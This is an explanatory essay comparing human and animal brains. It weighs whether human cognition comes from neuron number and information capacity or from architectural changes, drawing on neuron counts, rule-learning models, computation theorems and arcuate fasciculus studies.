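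Herculano-Houzel claims that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Her rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kg, and the human count of 86 billion is 92% of that. She left humans out when fitting the rule, so the human count is a real test of it. Gabi, Collins and colleagues (2010), in *Cellular Scaling Rules for the Brains of an Extended Number of Primate Species*, found that five more primate species also fitted the rule. Because primate neurons are densely packed, humans have about seven times as many as a rodent with a brain of the same weight would have. But chimpanzee neurons are densely packed too, so this inherited feature cannot explain why humans differ from chimpanzees.

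The human cortex fits the primate scaling rule less well than the whole brain does. The rule predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kg, and humans have 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, but the shortfall is more than a third. It is partly offset in the whole-brain total by a cerebellum with slightly more neurons than predicted. Human cortex has about 13 million neurons per gram, compared with 24 million in the macaque. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) argue in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that lower density means larger neurons on average, including their branches, because the other cells in the brain vary little in size. The average human cortical neuron may therefore have longer or more numerous branches than it would if the human brain were simply a scaled-up version of a smaller primate's.

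The claim also covers only neuron totals for large divisions of the brain. Herculano-Houzel accepts that changes in the relative size and connections of particular areas may contribute to human thought alongside the large number of neurons. Her counts rule out the idea that the human brain needed a new way of packing neurons, but they are compatible with changes in architecture.

### How certain the human counts are

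The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the four results as roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

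Nobody knows why the two results differ. The women's brains were lighter, and adjusting for weight would raise their average to about 79 billion neurons, but among the five women a heavier brain did not mean more neurons. Goriely also considers age and undetected errors in the procedure as possible explanations. He does not dispute that counting was an advance, but thinks that scaling laws based on so few brains are poorly supported.

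Counts of neurons in the human cortex are just as uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Given six to eight billion for the chimpanzee, humans have 1.3 to 3.5 times as many cortical neurons. Humans have more on every estimate, which is the most important condition for the size account. The estimates vary too much to show whether the human cortex falls exactly on the primate line, or to support an argument that depends on humans having precisely twice as many neurons as chimpanzees.

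### The elephant

In 2009 Herculano-Houzel estimated how many neurons an African elephant's brain would have under the primate and rodent scaling rules. The primate rule gave 241 billion neurons, 62 billion of them in the cortex. The rodent rule gave 23 billion, with 3 billion in the cortex. Because earlier work had found that neurons are sparse in elephant cortex, she thought the rodent rule more likely to apply and suggested that elephants might have far fewer neurons than humans.

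Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one adult male elephant to count its neurons. The brain weighed 4.6 kg and contained 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had more than twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

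So the total number of neurons predicts ability poorly, and so does the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, which Herculano-Houzel's group had favoured until then. Humans are still ahead in the number of neurons in the cortex alone. The group changed its hypothesis after a bad result, but the change wasn't arbitrary. In 2005, two other researchers, Roth and Dicke, had already proposed the number of cortical neurons and the speed of nerve signals as the best predictors.

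The cerebellum does more than control movement, so leaving it out also needs a justification. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and social thought. Most mammals in Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' comparisons have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, but the elephant has 45. They suggest that the extra neurons handle signals from the trunk or very low-pitched calls, and the unusual ratio makes a special function of this sort plausible. Their cortical count still predicts that elephants are less able than chimpanzees, but this is hard to check because few tests suit both a trunk and a hand.

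### Whales, dolphins and birds

Whales and dolphins are a harder case, because some of them may have more cortical neurons than humans. Roth and Dicke estimated about 11 billion for the false killer whale, close to their 11.5 billion for humans. But they multiplied the volume of the cortex by the density in a few patches, a method that gave about twice the later count for the elephant. Using better sampling with a microscope, Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice the number that similar methods give for humans.

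If that estimate is right, mammals with more cortical neurons are not always more intelligent, unless pilot whales have abilities that nobody has detected. Neuron number might still predict intelligence if we compare only brains of the same general type. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that the brains of groups such as carnivores and monkeys differ at most levels of anatomy, so size comparisons between groups reveal little about ability. Comparing humans with chimpanzees would still be valid under this restriction. But if neuron number predicts ability only among brains with a similar organisation, then organisation matters too.

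Evidence from crows and parrots supports neuron number as a better measure than brain weight. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues applied the dissolving method to 28 bird species. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g, but its pallium, the region that corresponds most closely to mammalian cortex, contains about 1.2 billion neurons. That is slightly more than the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is nearly four times as heavy. The pallium of the blue-and-yellow macaw, a parrot, has about 1.9 billion neurons, more than the cortex of a rhesus macaque.

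These numbers help explain how crows can pass tests such as relational matching with brains smaller than a walnut, but not why crows sometimes match apes that have several times as many cortical neurons. Most of the bird pallium lacks the layers of mammalian cortex, so evolution has produced similar abilities with more than one layout.

### Primates and small-brained human relatives

The size account should work best within the primates, where brains follow one scaling rule. Herculano-Houzel notes that a human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon. If each tripling brought the same gain in ability, gorillas would be as far ahead of baboons as humans are of gorillas. Judged by accumulated achievement, they are not nearly that far ahead. She answers that neurons work in combination, so ability may rise much faster than their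 number or jump when the number passes some threshold. That is possible, but the neuron counts are not evidence for it. Culture could also have widened the gap between humans and gorillas after a modest gain in individual ability.

Extinct human relatives with small brains provide another test. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml, barely larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of roughly 465 to 610 ml. Scaling up the chimpanzee's cortical neuron count in proportion to brain volume gives about 6 to 8 billion cortical neurons for *H. floresiensis* and about 7 to 12 billion for *H. naledi*. These are rough guesses, because nobody can measure neuron density in a fossil.

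*Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* both lived long after larger-brained humans had appeared. The remains of *floresiensis* date from about 100,000 to 60,000 years ago, and archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave. Wild chimpanzees do not make flaked stone tools, so if *floresiensis* made these, something besides neuron number must explain the difference, perhaps better hands, a habit of copying others or changes in wiring. The discoverers of *naledi* claim that it buried its dead, which would be much stronger evidence that a small brain can support complex behaviour. Other archaeologists dispute the burials, so *naledi* is still weak evidence against the size account.

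### Is the human prefrontal cortex unusually large?

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps with planning and self-control. If it grew out of proportion in humans, the human brain is more than an enlarged ape brain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* cites measurements by the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put the prefrontal share of the neocortex at nearly 30% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and around 10% in small primates. The share rises with brain size across these species, so the high human figure might continue that trend rather than reflect a human specialisation.

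Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted neurons instead. They cut the cortex of humans and seven other primate species from front to back into 2 mm slices and dissolved each slice. The prefrontal region held about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates, and human prefrontal tissue had the volume expected for its number of neurons.

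The two results differ partly because Brodmann measured the prefrontal region's share of the cortex's surface, while the 2016 study measured its share of the neurons. A region with sparsely packed neurons can have a large share of the surface but a small share of the neurons. Brodmann also defined areas by their cell structure, whereas the 2016 study counted only the tissue in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, which left out prefrontal tissue further back.

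Donahue and colleagues drew the boundaries of the prefrontal cortex on brain scans in 2018. They found that its share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and its share of the white matter, which contains the long connections, was up to 1.7 times as large. A modest prefrontal enlargement, with a larger difference in the connections, therefore seems more likely than the near doubling in Brodmann's figures. Even if the prefrontal cortex held 8% of cortical neurons in both species, humans would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and chimpanzees about half a billion, so the size account can explain why humans have many more prefrontal neurons without any change in proportions.

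### Brain size and test scores among people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on cognitive tests on average. In 2019, Cox and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.28 between brain volume and test scores in about 29,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores (0.28 squared). A 2022 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues, with more than 26,000 participants, found that most reasonable ways of combining the evidence give a correlation in the mid-0.20s.

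Family background might produce such a correlation if, for example, richer parents gave their children better food and better schools. Herculano-Houzel cited a small study from 2000 that found no significant correlation within families. Studies with larger samples have overturned that result. Lee and colleagues reported in 2019 that among 1,022 people in an American brain-scanning project, siblings with larger brains tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Brain size, or something that varies with it, therefore seems to have a small effect on scores.

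Applying this correlation to other species would be a mistake. A chimpanzee's brain is about 925 ml smaller than the human average, or 7.1 standard deviations if human brain volume has a standard deviation of 130 ml, about a tenth of the average. With a correlation of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 15 points for IQ, the expected loss is 7.1 × 0.28 × 15, or about 30 points, which would give the chimpanzee an IQ of 70. Most people with an IQ of 70 can hold a conversation and learn to read, but no chimpanzee can do either.

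The calculation fails because differences between people and differences between species have different causes. Adult human brains vary in size by tens of per cent, while mammalian brains vary about 100,000-fold. Within a species, a larger brain does not necessarily contain more neurons. Herculano-Houzel found no link between brain size and neuron number in preliminary work on rats, and the counts from the five women showed none either. Differences between people may depend more on the number and type of connections, which both genes and experience affect. The weak correlation among humans is therefore not evidence against the size account, and a stronger one would not have confirmed it.

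## How more capacity could produce new kinds of thought

Humans have more cortical neurons than any other ape, but that does not explain why the extra neurons would give people grammar and algebra instead of just a better memory. To explain this, Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that a single genetic increase in information capacity can account for language, complex tools, reasoning about other minds and abstract thought. They accept that people acquire these skills, so the advantage they want to explain is mainly an ability to learn.

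### One change, three predictions

A listener has to remember the start of a sentence until it ends, a toolmaker has to keep track of several steps, and someone guessing what a friend believes has to remember what the friend saw. All three depend on the same memory, attention and learning. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a better faculty for social reasoning or tool use would not help much if its results could not reach these shared systems.

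They make three predictions. Animals should have some success even on tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human faculty. Humans should beat other species on simple tests of learning and memory. Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new kinds of ability.

They mainly object that the experiments behind theories that name one special ability are confounded. If a chimpanzee fails a grammar test and also forgets the beginning of long sentences, the failure does not show that it lacks a faculty for grammar. But people remember a sentence much better than the same words in random order, so the chimpanzee might remember sentences badly because it cannot organise them.

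Cantlon and Piantadosi describe the biological change as an increase in the density of neurons in the cortex. But human cortex has only about half as many neurons per gram as macaque cortex, so an increase in the total number of neurons fits the counts better.

### Why three items are too few for ABAB

Suppose a learner can hold three items in mind and watches the sequence ABAB. When the fourth item arrives, the first drops out, leaving BAB. The learner never has both AB pairs in mind at once, so it cannot compare them and notice that the second repeats the first. A learner with room for four items can make this comparison, even though the fourth place in memory is just like the other three.

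Cantlon and Piantadosi apply the same reasoning to other rules. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four things. A nested pattern, in which each A needs a matching B, can't be told apart from simple alternation until the sequence reaches AABB, because AB fits both.

The three-item learner can still learn that B always follows A and A always follows B, which is enough to predict each item in the sequence from the last one alone. But it has not learned that a pair is repeating, which would help it recognise CDCD. To test the theory, researchers therefore need to see whether an animal transfers the pattern to new items. Some abstract patterns need fewer than four items, such as the X–Y–X pattern that seven-month-old infants recognise in new syllables.

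A threshold at four items also fits the animal evidence poorly. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that baboons perform above chance on sequences of up to four locations, and that chimpanzees can recall five or six numerals shown together. If animals could use all of that memory to find patterns, a baboon should be able to notice ABAB. Yet bonobos had great difficulty telling blue–yellow from yellow–blue, which involves only two items. Recalling items may be easier than comparing them. If so, the number of items an animal can recall is not a good measure of the capacity it needs to find patterns.

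The evidence from children is also mixed. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a scheme in which children can relate one thing at age one, two at age two, three at age five and four at age eleven. But they also suggest that between ages three and five, children become able to use rules across four items. Both claims can be true only if some four-item rules are much easier than others.

Tests of false belief give better support. In a typical test, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. Children usually succeed from about age five. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a finding that the ability to relate several things at once explains 80% of the age-related variation in these scores among three- to five-year-olds. Researchers measured that ability with tasks that do not involve other minds, such as working out that Ann is taller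 than Carl if she is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. The theory predicts this kind of link between domains. But vocabulary and many other abilities also improve between three and five, so the correlation cannot show that greater capacity caused the higher scores.

### When a rule becomes shorter than the data

Cantlon and Piantadosi make the idea more precise with a computer model of rule learning. The model receives a string of letters and searches for a short program that would produce it, using operations such as pairing, repeating, alternating and reversing. For *abbabbabb*, one such program pairs *b* with *b*, pairs *a* with the result, and repeats the whole thing three times. A learner that has found this program can continue the pattern indefinitely, unlike one that has only memorised the nine letters.

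In the model, a program shorter than the data counts as evidence of a pattern. To see why the length of the data matters, suppose for simplicity that each letter, number and operation in a program adds one unit to its length.

| String | Length | Program | Cost | Is the program shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 3 | repeat(a, 3) | 3 | no |
| aaaa | 4 | repeat(a, 4) | 3 | yes |
| abab | 4 | repeat(pair(a, b), 2) | 5 | no |
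| ababab | 6 | repeat(pair(a, b), 3) | 5 | yes |
| abbabb | 6 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 2) | 7 | no |
| abbabbabb | 9 | repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3) | 7 | yes |

Cantlon and Piantadosi used a larger set of operations and compared the length of every possible string with the length of the shortest program that would produce it. For short strings, the program was generally no shorter than the data. Programs shorter than the data became available once the learner had enough memory for more than four or five items. With less memory, even an ideal learner would do best to memorise what it saw.

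But the threshold depends on the learner's operations as well as on its memory. In the simplified example, a program for alternating letters first saves space at six letters. Suppose the learner also had an operation, alternate(*a*, *b*, *n*), that writes the two letters in turn until there are *n* of them. This would take four units however long the string was, so it would save space from five letters onwards. In this example, adding the operation to the learner's design has the same effect as adding one place to its memory. A learner that had no way to represent repetition could not detect it, however much memory it had.

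Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that humans and other primates start with the same basic abilities, including statistical learning, sorting things into categories and a grasp of order and repetition. They cite an experiment that taught symbol sequences to Amazonian adults, American adults and children, and macaques. All the human groups tended to extend the sequences hierarchically, nesting one part inside another, while macaques did so only after additional training. Children with better working memory were more likely to use the hierarchical strategy, and crows later did at least as well as macaques. These results suggest that macaques can learn the strategy, but not that they discover it the way people do. *Sequences and animal intelligence* questions the evidence for recursion in crows and notes that models of simple associative learning are good at predicting how animals learn sequences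 of behaviour.

### Two results from computer science

Cantlon and Piantadosi also use two mathematical results about computers with limited memory. The first concerns *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine can recognise with a fixed number of internal states. Strings made by repeating AB form a regular language, because the machine needs only two states, one for when the next letter should be A and one for when it should be B. Strings with any number of As followed by the same number of Bs do not, because the machine has to count the As and there is no limit to how many there may be. Nested clauses pose a similar problem. In "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", a reader reads three nouns and then has to match each with its verb.

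Computer scientists proved more than sixty years ago that a machine can recognise only regular languages if its memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can move a machine into a different class of ability.

The second result is the *space hierarchy theorem*, which shows that a machine can solve additional problems if its memory is allowed to grow faster as inputs get longer. By contrast, giving a standard theoretical computer a second memory tape does not let it solve any additional problems. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as a sign that the amount of memory matters more than such changes in design.

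### Applying the theorems to a brain of fixed size

Both theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a brain does not grow when it hears a longer sentence. Mathematically, any brain is a machine with an enormous but finite number of states, so without outside help, human and chimpanzee brains can both recognise only regular languages. Consistent with this, Cantlon and Piantadosi report that people cannot cope with more than about two levels of nesting in sentences like the one about the senator.

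With pencil and paper, a person can check nested brackets in a formula of any length, because they can add more paper as needed. This ability crosses the line between regular and non-regular languages, but the extra memory comes from writing, which is part of culture.

The theorem does not set a threshold for inputs of any particular length. Even if it did, the required memory would be tiny. For an input of a million items, log(log *n*) is about 4.3 in base 2. Every animal brain can store far more than four or five bits, so such a threshold could not separate humans from chimpanzees.

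The space hierarchy theorem is no better suited to the argument. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled human information capacity, but doubling makes no difference in the standard theorem, because a machine with half the memory can use a larger alphabet in which each symbol stands for two of the old ones. The theorem requires memory to grow at a faster rate, for example in proportion to *n*² instead of *n*. Even then, it guarantees only that some additional problem becomes solvable, and that problem may have nothing to do with language or analogy.

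The comparison with a second tape even helps the architecture account. To check whether a string of *n* letters reads the same in both directions, a one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to *n*², while a two-tape machine needs a number proportional to *n*. For a thousand letters, that is roughly a million steps versus a few thousand. Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity as information per unit of time, so by their definition a layout that saves time increases capacity.

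One extra bit of memory roughly doubles the number of As that a finite machine can match with Bs, since a three-bit counter can count to 7 and a four-bit counter to 15. This steadily improves an existing ability rather than producing a new one. The rule-learning model supports the theory better, because it shows how a learner with too little memory could miss a rule altogether.

### Measuring capacity

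If capacity explains why humans do better on so many tasks, researchers need a way to measure it that doesn't rely on performance on those tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss several methods. One estimates how many bits people process per second from how much longer they take to respond as the number of options increases. Another tests how well a person or animal can predict the next item in a sequence such as *abbacabbac*. A third uses the speed of learning and the level at which performance stops improving, although an animal may also stop improving because it is bored.

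Each method measures performance on a particular task, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that results may differ between simple vision and object recognition, or between social and physical problems. They say evolution doubled human information capacity, but also cite estimates that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons and that human memories fade a third as fast as those of monkeys. These figures measure different things, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one estimate of capacity that would predict success at language or reasoning.

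Researchers can also infer capacity from the brain itself. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) assumes that cognitive capacity is proportional to the number of neurons in the cortex, and that channel capacity, the rate at which the brain can carry information, is proportional to the number in the whole brain. It concludes that mammals' cognitive capacity rises in proportion to their channel capacity. But this conclusion depends on both assumptions, and we cannot test them with the neuron counts. On the same assumptions, an elephant would have three times the channel capacity of a human and about a third of the cognitive capacity.

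Whether species show a difference at all can also depend on the task. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* describes a review of experiments in which animals had to remember a sample and pick its match after a delay. Monkeys and apes did no better than other animals, which counts against the prediction of steady differences in basic capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that primates and perhaps some birds perform similarly on such tests, but cite a different memory task on which pigeons forget about three times as fast as monkeys.

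Better organisation can also raise capacity without adding anything to the brain. *Representational recoding and capacity limits* describes effective capacity, *C*, as proportional to *K* × *I*, where *K* is the number of units that a mind can keep active and *I* is the average information in each. Someone who can remember seven units, each a 0 or a 1, remembers seven bits. If that person learns to replace each group of three binary digits with a single numeral from 0 to 7, the same seven units hold 21 bits.

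A gene that made people better at grouping items would therefore look like a gene for greater capacity. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* considers whether differences in the settings of learning and grouping mechanisms could explain why humans learn sequences better than other animals do. These settings are part of the learning rules, so changing them would change the architecture, even without adding a new mechanism. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that recoding makes species hard to compare. They also argue that language, once learned, increases capacity, which means that some of the capacity they measure in adults comes from culture.

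### What animals' partial success can show

Cantlon and Piantadosi predict that animals will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, but other theories predict this as well. They cite results from Ghirlanda and colleagues as evidence for a difference in capacity, but Ghirlanda and colleagues attribute those results to animals having a different kind of memory, based on fading traces. Stockholm University's *The difference between human and animal language* presents a broader version of this idea, in which only humans can recognise and remember the exact order of events.

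The two explanations may be connected, because remembering exact order takes a lot of memory. With ten possible stimuli, there are 100 sequences of two items, 1,000 of three and 100,000 of five. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* reports that Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest perhaps only the human brain has enough memory to handle this growth. In that case, greater capacity may have made a new kind of memory worthwhile without automatically producing it.

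Researchers found that monkeys and apes could detect a relation between two sounds separated by another sound, but Rawski and colleagues questioned whether this told us anything about the evolution of human syntax. Watson, Burkart and colleagues (2021) defend the research in *Reply to comment on "Nonadjacent dependency processing in monkeys, apes, and humans"*, arguing that the criticism assumes that people always process language hierarchically, which remains an open question. A machine with a fixed number of states can connect two sounds across a gap of fixed length, so success on the task does not require nested grammar. The result fits both the view that humans merely have more of an older ability and the view that humans evolved hierarchical syntax later.

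### Simulations of symbolic thought

Hummel and Heaton (2025) argue in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* that symbolic thought needs particular mechanisms. They started with LISA, an existing computer model of how people reason by analogy. To represent that a box is larger than a toy, LISA's simulated neurons for "larger" fire in time with those for "box", and those for "smaller" fire in time with those for "toy". The two groups fire at different times, so the model does not confuse them. This temporary linking, called *dynamic binding*, lets the model represent the opposite relation by pairing the same neurons differently. Hummel and Heaton think that cats, monkeys and even fruit flies are capable of dynamic binding.

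They propose that symbolic thought also needs two other abilities. One is joining the separate links into a single relation, such as "the box is larger than the toy". The other is *structure mapping*, which means working out which parts of one situation correspond to which parts of another and remembering those correspondences. Hummel and Heaton removed the first ability by replacing each relation with two separate statements that had exactly the same features, such as "the box is large" and "the toy is small". They removed the second by setting the model's learning rate for correspondences to zero.

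This gave them four versions of the model, which they tested on four tasks. In each task, the model compared a new scene with a single remembered one and had to identify which object had some useful property. Hummel and Heaton designed the tasks so that the model could not find the answer from the objects' own features. In the three harder tasks, superficial similarities pointed to the wrong answer.

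| Task | Binding only | With relations | With mapping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a table is safe to walk on | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| Decide whether a toy can go on top of a box | failed | solved | failed | solved |
| Recognise a stick as a tool for catching termites | failed | failed | solved | solved |
| Work out where water goes in an unfamiliar coffee maker | failed | failed | failed | solved |

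The termite task shows how mapping helped. The new stick had the same shape as a useful stick in memory but the colour of a useless one. Versions with mapping first matched the sticks by shape, then used that match to overrule the misleading colour. On the toy task, the mapping-only version failed even when Hummel and Heaton let it go through the information twice. In a seventeenth simulation, a model also failed when it had the relation "smaller than" in memory but could not perceive it in the new scene.

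In this model, neither ability can replace the other. Hummel and Heaton suggest that symbolic thought evolved late because at least two mutations had to occur in the same organism. The simulations are much weaker evidence for this evolutionary claim. The researchers designed the tasks to require particular abilities and specified the features of the objects by hand, so the failures caused by removing an ability are not surprising. The results also do not show that genes must specify these abilities, since a brain might develop them through learning. Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that large language models solve some analogies without either ability built in.

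Hummel and Heaton also did not vary the size of their model's memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi varied how much data their rule-learning model could hold in memory but kept its operations the same. Each pair therefore left untested the factor that the other considers decisive. "The box is larger than the toy" involves two objects and two roles, so representing it might require room for four items. If so, a smaller capacity could produce the same failures that Hummel and Heaton produced by removing relations. On Hummel and Heaton's view, more room would only let an animal store more separate facts about large and small things. A better test would start with a learner that can neither represent relations nor map them, enlarge it in steps while giving it the same training, and see whether it begins to do both.

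## Wiring, cell types and the language system

Anatomy can partly answer whether human thought needed new mechanisms or only a larger brain. Researchers have compared the connections, cells and development of human brains with those of other primates and found many differences. But a difference in organisation is not by itself evidence against the view that a larger brain was enough, because a brain cannot grow much without changing how its parts connect.

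### Why larger brains need different wiring

A neuron has a limited number of synapses, the contacts through which it signals to other neurons. If each neuron had 10,000 synapses, to use a round figure, and each led to a different neuron, it would reach one in 700,000 of the others in a chimpanzee's cortex, which has about 7 billion neurons, and one in 1.6 million in a human cortex, which has 16 billion. A human neuron would need about 23,000 synapses to reach the same share of its cortex as a chimpanzee neuron. With fewer, local groups of neurons have to do more of the processing.

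A human brain has 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's and is about 1.5 times as long in each direction, so signals take about 1.5 times as long to cross it through fibres of the same thickness. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, roughly in proportion to their diameter. To match the chimpanzee's travel time, each fibre would have to be about 1.5 times as thick as well as 1.5 times as long, and would fill about 3.3 times the space. In 1994 Ringo and colleagues suggested that large brains avoid the delay by handling fast tasks within one hemisphere. If so, the two hemispheres could specialise without any gene for specialisation.

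To test whether a human brain feature reflects more than an increase in brain size, researchers can measure how the feature varies with brain size in other primates, predict its value for a primate brain of human size, and check whether humans differ from that prediction. Stronger evidence would be a bundle of fibres that ends somewhere that brain size cannot explain, or a trait that human neurons keep when they grow outside a human brain. To show that the feature improves thinking, researchers would also need to find that altering it alters an ability.

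### The arcuate fasciculus

The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that curves from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to the frontal lobe. In humans it connects the main language areas and is usually stronger on the left. One branch starts in the superior temporal gyrus, the upper ridge of the temporal lobe, and helps people repeat what they hear. Another starts in the middle temporal gyrus, the ridge below, and helps with word meaning and sentence structure.

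Until recently, most researchers thought that only humans had the middle temporal branch of the arcuate. *A comprehensive atlas of white matter tracts in the chimpanzee* reports that the chimpanzee's arcuate goes no further than the superior temporal gyrus. The evidence comes from diffusion MRI, which detects the direction water moves through brain tissue. Software uses these directions to reconstruct the likely paths of fibres, but it can miss thin bundles and draw false ones.

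Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, compared 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques. They described each point on the cortex by its connections to 18 tracts that all three species have, then searched the other species for the closest match. The connections found only in humans were mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, not in the prefrontal cortex. In the middle temporal gyrus, even the best-matching points in chimpanzees had no arcuate fibres. In the lower frontal cortex, chimpanzees had some and macaques had none. Bryant and colleagues therefore suggest that the arcuate tract spread first in the frontal lobe of apes and later in the temporal lobe of humans.

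Two months later, Becker, Eichner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees* that chimpanzees do have the middle temporal branch. They scanned the brains of 20 chimpanzees that had died in the wild, in sanctuaries or in zoos, and compared them with 20 living people. The chimpanzee scans had a resolution of 0.5 mm, compared with 1.8 mm in the scans that Bryant and colleagues used. Software that follows only the most likely direction at each point found the branch in 8 of the 20 chimpanzees, while software that samples many possible paths found it in all 20.

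The middle temporal branch is much weaker in chimpanzees than in humans. The table shows its strength divided by that of the superior temporal branch, calculated from the medians that Becker and colleagues report.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Humans | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The ratio is about 90 times as high in humans on the left and 113 times as high on the right. Strength here is the number of paths that the software reconstructs, not a count of real fibres, but the reversal is too large to dismiss. Becker and colleagues conclude that human evolution strengthened an existing connection instead of creating a new one. That weakens the claim of a difference in kind, though a change in the balance of connections is still a change in architecture.

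Genes may not have produced the whole difference. The middle temporal branch was stronger on the left in eight of the nine zoo chimpanzees with usable data, compared with two of the six wild ones. These numbers are too small for a statistical test, but they suggest that living conditions may affect the tract. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues reported in 2014 that learning to read changes the arcuate in people. Researchers who compare educated humans with chimpanzees may therefore attribute some effects of schooling to genes.

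More distant relatives also have the tract. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus* (2025) traced single neurons in four macaques and found fibres running from temporal and parietal cortex to prefrontal regions. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* reports a version in marmosets, small South American monkeys. The arcuate fasciculus is therefore not unique to humans, although its reach into the middle temporal gyrus may be.

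Eichert, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-species cortical alignment identifies different types of anatomical reorganization*, tested whether growth alone could explain that reach. They compared 20 humans, 5 chimpanzees and 5 macaques. They matched areas across species using myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, which is densest in sensory and movement areas. This showed how much each part of the cortex had stretched or moved. They then applied the same changes to maps of where each tract ends in chimpanzees and macaques, and compared the results with the human maps.

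The prediction was good for several tracts, which means that they had only moved with the areas they served. The arcuate matched worst, because in humans it ends in parts of the temporal lobe that stretching did not predict. This is the best anatomical evidence for a change beyond growth. But the chimpanzee maps did not include the weak branch that Becker and colleagues later found, so the comparison probably made the human tract look newer than it is. Growth might also redirect fibres in ways that a model of stretching leaves out.

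The link to cognition is less direct. Bryant and colleagues looked up the regions that differ most from other primates in a database of human brain-scan experiments and found that they tend to be active in language and social tasks. This doesn't show that the regions' connections made those abilities possible. In 2013 López-Barroso and colleagues found that people with stronger connections in the left arcuate were better at learning new words. Nobody knows, however, what the middle temporal branch does in chimpanzees.

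In *A Brain for Speech*, Aboitiz (2018) argues that the arcuate is part of a circuit that keeps sounds in memory by silently repeating them. On this view, new wiring let early humans hold more words in mind, so a change in architecture increased capacity. Aboitiz also describes a human pathway that runs directly from the cortex to the neurons controlling the vocal folds. In other primates, the cortex connects to these neurons only through intermediate cells. Better control of the voice would help with speech, but it cannot explain grammar, because sign languages have grammar as rich as that of spoken languages.

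### The growth of association cortex

Association cortex combines information from the senses, memory and other sources. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* (Wei, de Lange and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees. Some frontal association areas were up to 4.0 times as large in humans, while the areas that control movement and register touch were 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. The difference was smaller when averaged across whole networks, with association networks having expanded 1.2 times as much as those for vision, touch and movement.

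Wei and colleagues also studied genes near human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that have changed unusually fast in the human line. The genes that are especially active in the brain were more active in areas that had expanded more, with a correlation of 0.49. Variants of these genes are associated with differences in intelligence among people. But a gene's activity in an adult brain area does not show that the gene made the area grow. As with brain size, differences among people are also a poor guide to differences between species.

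Researchers disagree about whether this expansion needs a special explanation. Magielse and colleagues conclude that the human neocortex as a whole is about as large as the primate trend predicts. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) describes the expansion of association cortex as an outlier from the same trend. Both could be right, because the total volume can follow the trend while the relative sizes of the parts change.

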